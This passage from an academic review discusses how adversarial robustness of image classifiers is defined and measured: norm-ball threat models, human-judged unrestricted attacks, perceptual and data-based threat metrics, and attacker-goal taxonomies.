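where C is the largest change in the true probabilities within B(x), averaged over inputs. Lowering R_old therefore helps at first, but only down to C. In their one-dimensional example, C was about 0.12. If training lowers R_old to 0.02, R_self must be at least 0.10, because the classifier is now too insensitive to real changes in the class probabilities. They offer this as an explanation for robust overfitting, which Dong and colleagues attributed to label noise.

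Networks trained poorly with proper distances in practice, so Pang and colleagues used squared error, which has similar bounds. They tested the change on CIFAR-10 by switching a ResNet-18 from KL divergence to squared error, with a cap on the loss. With PGD training, the switch raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.4% to 49.6% and accuracy on unaltered images from 82.5% to 82.8%. With TRADES, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 49.6% and accuracy on unaltered images from 81.5% to 83.8%.

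These modest gains don't test the idea that predictions should follow the data, because the training loss still compares the prediction on a perturbed picture with the original picture's label. Matyasko and Chau's critic never used the original label for a perturbed picture. For evaluation, Pang and colleagues also assume that the most likely class stays the same throughout the ball. With two classes, the probability of "frog" may fall from 90% to 60% but not to 40%. Under this assumption, their test score is ordinary robust accuracy. Without it, replacing the KL divergence with a count of wrong answers would give exactly the error-region risk of Diochnos and colleagues.

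### Asking people

Scoring by the error region requires the true label of the perturbed input, and the most direct way to get it is to ask people. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which an attacker could submit any image, without starting from an original picture or staying within a norm ball. The attack would succeed if the model confidently answered "bicycle" for an image that every human judge agreed clearly showed a bird, or the reverse.

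A model could also decline to answer, but it had to reach at least 80% accuracy on a private set of ordinary pictures so that defenders couldn't submit models that always declined. Attackers would have full access to the model's code and weights, and a single confident mistake would break the defence. The first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days would win half the prize money.

Under these rules, it doesn't matter whether a perturbation changes the class. An attacker who turned a bird into a bicycle would gain nothing if the model answered "bicycle", and neither would one who turned it into a smudge, because the judges wouldn't agree on a class. Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because people can tell them apart in almost any image. The rules would be harder to apply to CIFAR-10's cats and dogs, because the judges would disagree about many attacked images.

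Human checks also slow testing. The proposal allowed each team ten attacks a day, whereas a standard benchmark attacks thousands of pictures automatically. The proposal also wouldn't show which of two broken defences is better, since it records only whether anyone has found a mistake.

Later work on unrestricted attacks mostly starts from a real picture and tries to keep the changes unnoticed. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines such an attack by three conditions: most people still give the picture its original label, the model gives it a different one, and people's average rating of how real the picture looks stays within a small tolerance of the rating for real pictures. This definition is label-preserving, but uses people's judgements instead of a norm.

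One study tested the requirement that attacked pictures look real, using six attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models. In the study, 346 people each rated 50 real and 50 attacked pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and the tolerated gap between the average ratings was 0.2 points. All six attacks failed. The most convincing one averaged −0.52, while real pictures in the same experiment averaged 0.59, a gap more than five times the tolerance. That attack also fooled the network on only about 8% of pictures. An attack that succeeded on 92% of pictures had the largest gap, 2.7 points.

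The study shows that people can usually spot these changes, but a visible change can leave the class intact. Participants rated how real the images looked and never named the object, so the ratings don't show whether the attacks met the condition on labels. This matters most for one of the diffusion attacks, which produced new images that only vaguely resembled the originals and often drew the main object abstractly. If people no longer recognised the object, some of the network's changed predictions may have been reasonable.

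### Automatic substitutes for people

Each SCOOTER study costs about £215, which is affordable for a final test but not for training, where the attack may produce millions of pictures. Researchers have therefore looked for formulas that match human judgement better than a norm does.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed one such threat model in 2021. It limits a perceptual distance computed by a neural network, like the LPIPS distance used in Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training. A small shift of the whole picture can then count as a small change even though it alters many pixel values. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* points out two weaknesses of such distances. Attackers can fool the networks that compute them, and the set of allowed perturbations has an irregular shape, so an attack like PGD can't easily bring a perturbation back into the set once it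 falls outside.

Fazlija and colleagues compared people's ratings with 15 automatic measures of the difference between an attacked picture and its original. Even the most consistent measure rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the ratings, and its correlation was close to zero for three of the six attacks. A better measure of visible change still wouldn't determine the true class, because one stroke can change a digit's class, while a picture of a horse still shows a horse after a large change in lighting. Tramèr and colleagues' lemma implies that a perfect substitute would be at least as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

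"Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions" proposes a threat model that uses labelled data instead of perceived similarity. For a picture x, it takes a selection of training pictures of other classes, 50 per class on ImageNet. The direction u from x to one of these pictures, x̃, is "unsafe", because moving far enough along it changes the class. The threat of a perturbation δ depends on how far it moves the picture in such a direction:

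$$d(x,\delta) \;=\; \max_{\tilde{x}}\; \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle,\, 0)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde{x}-x\rVert_2}$$

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is the length of the part of δ that points along u. A threat of 1 means the perturbation has moved the picture halfway to one of another class. Suppose x shows a dog, and a photograph of a fire engine is at an ℓ2 distance of 130 from it. A perturbation of length 30 straight towards the fire engine has a threat of 30/65, or 0.46. A perturbation of the same length at a right angle to all the unsafe directions has a threat of 0. Random noise is close to the second case, because in a space of 150,528 colour values it is almost at a right angle to any given direction.

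The paper compared several threat measures on 30 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and snow, at five strengths each. The data-based measure and DreamSim, a perceptual distance tuned on human judgements, both separated most of these corruptions from replacements of one photograph with another of a different class. Under the max norm, many corruptions were as large as the replacements, so it could not separate them. The data-based measure also needs no pretrained network, and an attack can easily keep a perturbation within its limit. A variant that counts only the object's pixels lowered the threat of a background change from 1.4 to 0 in one example.

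However, replacing a whole photograph is the easiest class change to detect. An attacker can add the features of a dog without moving towards any particular photograph of a dog. Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations usually changed people's answers at a length of 30. Such a perturbation has a threat of at most 0.46 relative to a photograph 130 away, about the typical distance in ImageNet. A limit of 1 would therefore allow many of these perturbations, unless a stored photograph of another class was much closer.

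The paper also tested six robust ImageNet networks against max-norm attacks of 16/255, with and without an added limit on the perturbations. The limit raised the best network's robust accuracy from 25% to 32% and the lowest score from 4% to 17%. The paper takes this as a sign that the limit removed unsafe perturbations. But removing perturbations of any kind can never lower a network's score, and nobody checked whether the ones removed had changed the class. The experiment also ran the standard attack and then shrank its perturbations to fit the limit, so an attack designed for the limit might have produced lower scores.

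### What a real attacker wants

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) took a computer security approach to threat models in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They argued that the rules should follow from an attacker's goals and abilities, and they sorted plausible attacks by the limits on what the attacker can submit.

| Limit on the attacker | Example | Must the change go unnoticed? | What must survive? |
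|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from a given original | They found no compelling case | Yes | Everything people can see |
| Same content as a given original | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter | No | The match |
| Nothing suspicious | A banned person passing a camera while guards watch | It must look genuine | Nothing in particular |
| Some required content | Spam or malware | No | The advert or the harmful function |
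| No limit | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | No | Nothing |

The norm ball best fits attacks in which the altered input must be indistinguishable from the original. "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports no compelling example of this case, the only one for which it found none. People who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with odd cropping or a large border, so the uploader can make visible changes. A spammer can write a new message from scratch, so there may be no original to perturb or label to preserve.

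An attacker can sometimes succeed without causing a labelling error. Researchers often mention stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. If a bag covers the sign, "no stop sign" is the correct label for the image, but the car may still drive through the junction. Designers have to deal with missing signs anyway, because signs also blow over in the wind.

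Security can also be a reason to keep the old label. Suppose a banned person wears a mask so convincing that people would take him for someone else. If human judgment of the picture determines the true label, a camera system that is also fooled has made no mistake under the error-region definition. The building's owner would disagree, because the owner needs to know who the person is, not whom he resembles. Diochnos and colleagues note that the old-label definition suits tasks like this, where the goal is to recover the original's label from a corrupted copy. The new label is right for a system that only has to describe what a picture shows.

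Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which resists max-norm changes of 0.3, against an attacker who only has to keep the digit readable. They left the digit and the pixels immediately around it unchanged but altered the rest of the background without limit. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically found an error within six tries. A larger norm ball would not fix this, because it would also contain images of other digits.

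An attacker with no limits can submit ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training makes this easier if it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, suggests choosing between models by how often attackers are likely to appear. With adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost 7.9 points of accuracy on unaltered pictures and gained at most 45.8 points under attack. It would therefore make fewer errors than the undefended network only if attacks made up more than about 15% of the inputs.

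### The case for the norm ball

Gilmer and colleagues explain why researchers adopted the norm ball despite these problems. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder ones. With the norm ball, researchers can label a vast number of new inputs without doing so by hand, and can check whether a perturbation is within the bound with a line of arithmetic.

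That precision helps when researchers disagree. In the dispute over the multi-resolution self-ensemble, Fort could prove that the first attack had exceeded the bound. If the rule had been that the picture must still look like a horse, the two sides might have argued about every picture. A fixed bound also stops defenders from dismissing a successful attack by claiming its perturbation doesn't count.

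According to Gilmer and colleagues, attacks had shown by 2018 that 18 published defences were less robust than first reported. Other teams could expose these errors because the claims of robustness all applied to a precisely defined set of perturbations.

The norm ball is also conservative at very small bounds, because a classifier that changes its answer over a difference nobody can see has made a mistake under any sensible definition. Passing the norm-ball test proves much less than failing it. Gilmer and colleagues report that the best defences for norm balls don't seem to generalise to other threat models, as the changed backgrounds on MNIST showed.

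Researchers can use the ball for convenience and still check labels that are in doubt. Fazlija and colleagues' roughly 5,000 ratings cost £215, or about 4p each. If naming a picture's class costs about the same, having three people label each of the 2,629 pictures that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' network would cost around £340. The check would have to be repeated for each new model, since each attack produces different pictures. It would also miss invariance-based errors, where the true class changes but the network's answer doesn't. Labelling all 10,000 attacked pictures, for about £1,300, could catch some of these errors, but finding many would require an attack that tries to change the class while keeping the network's answer the same.
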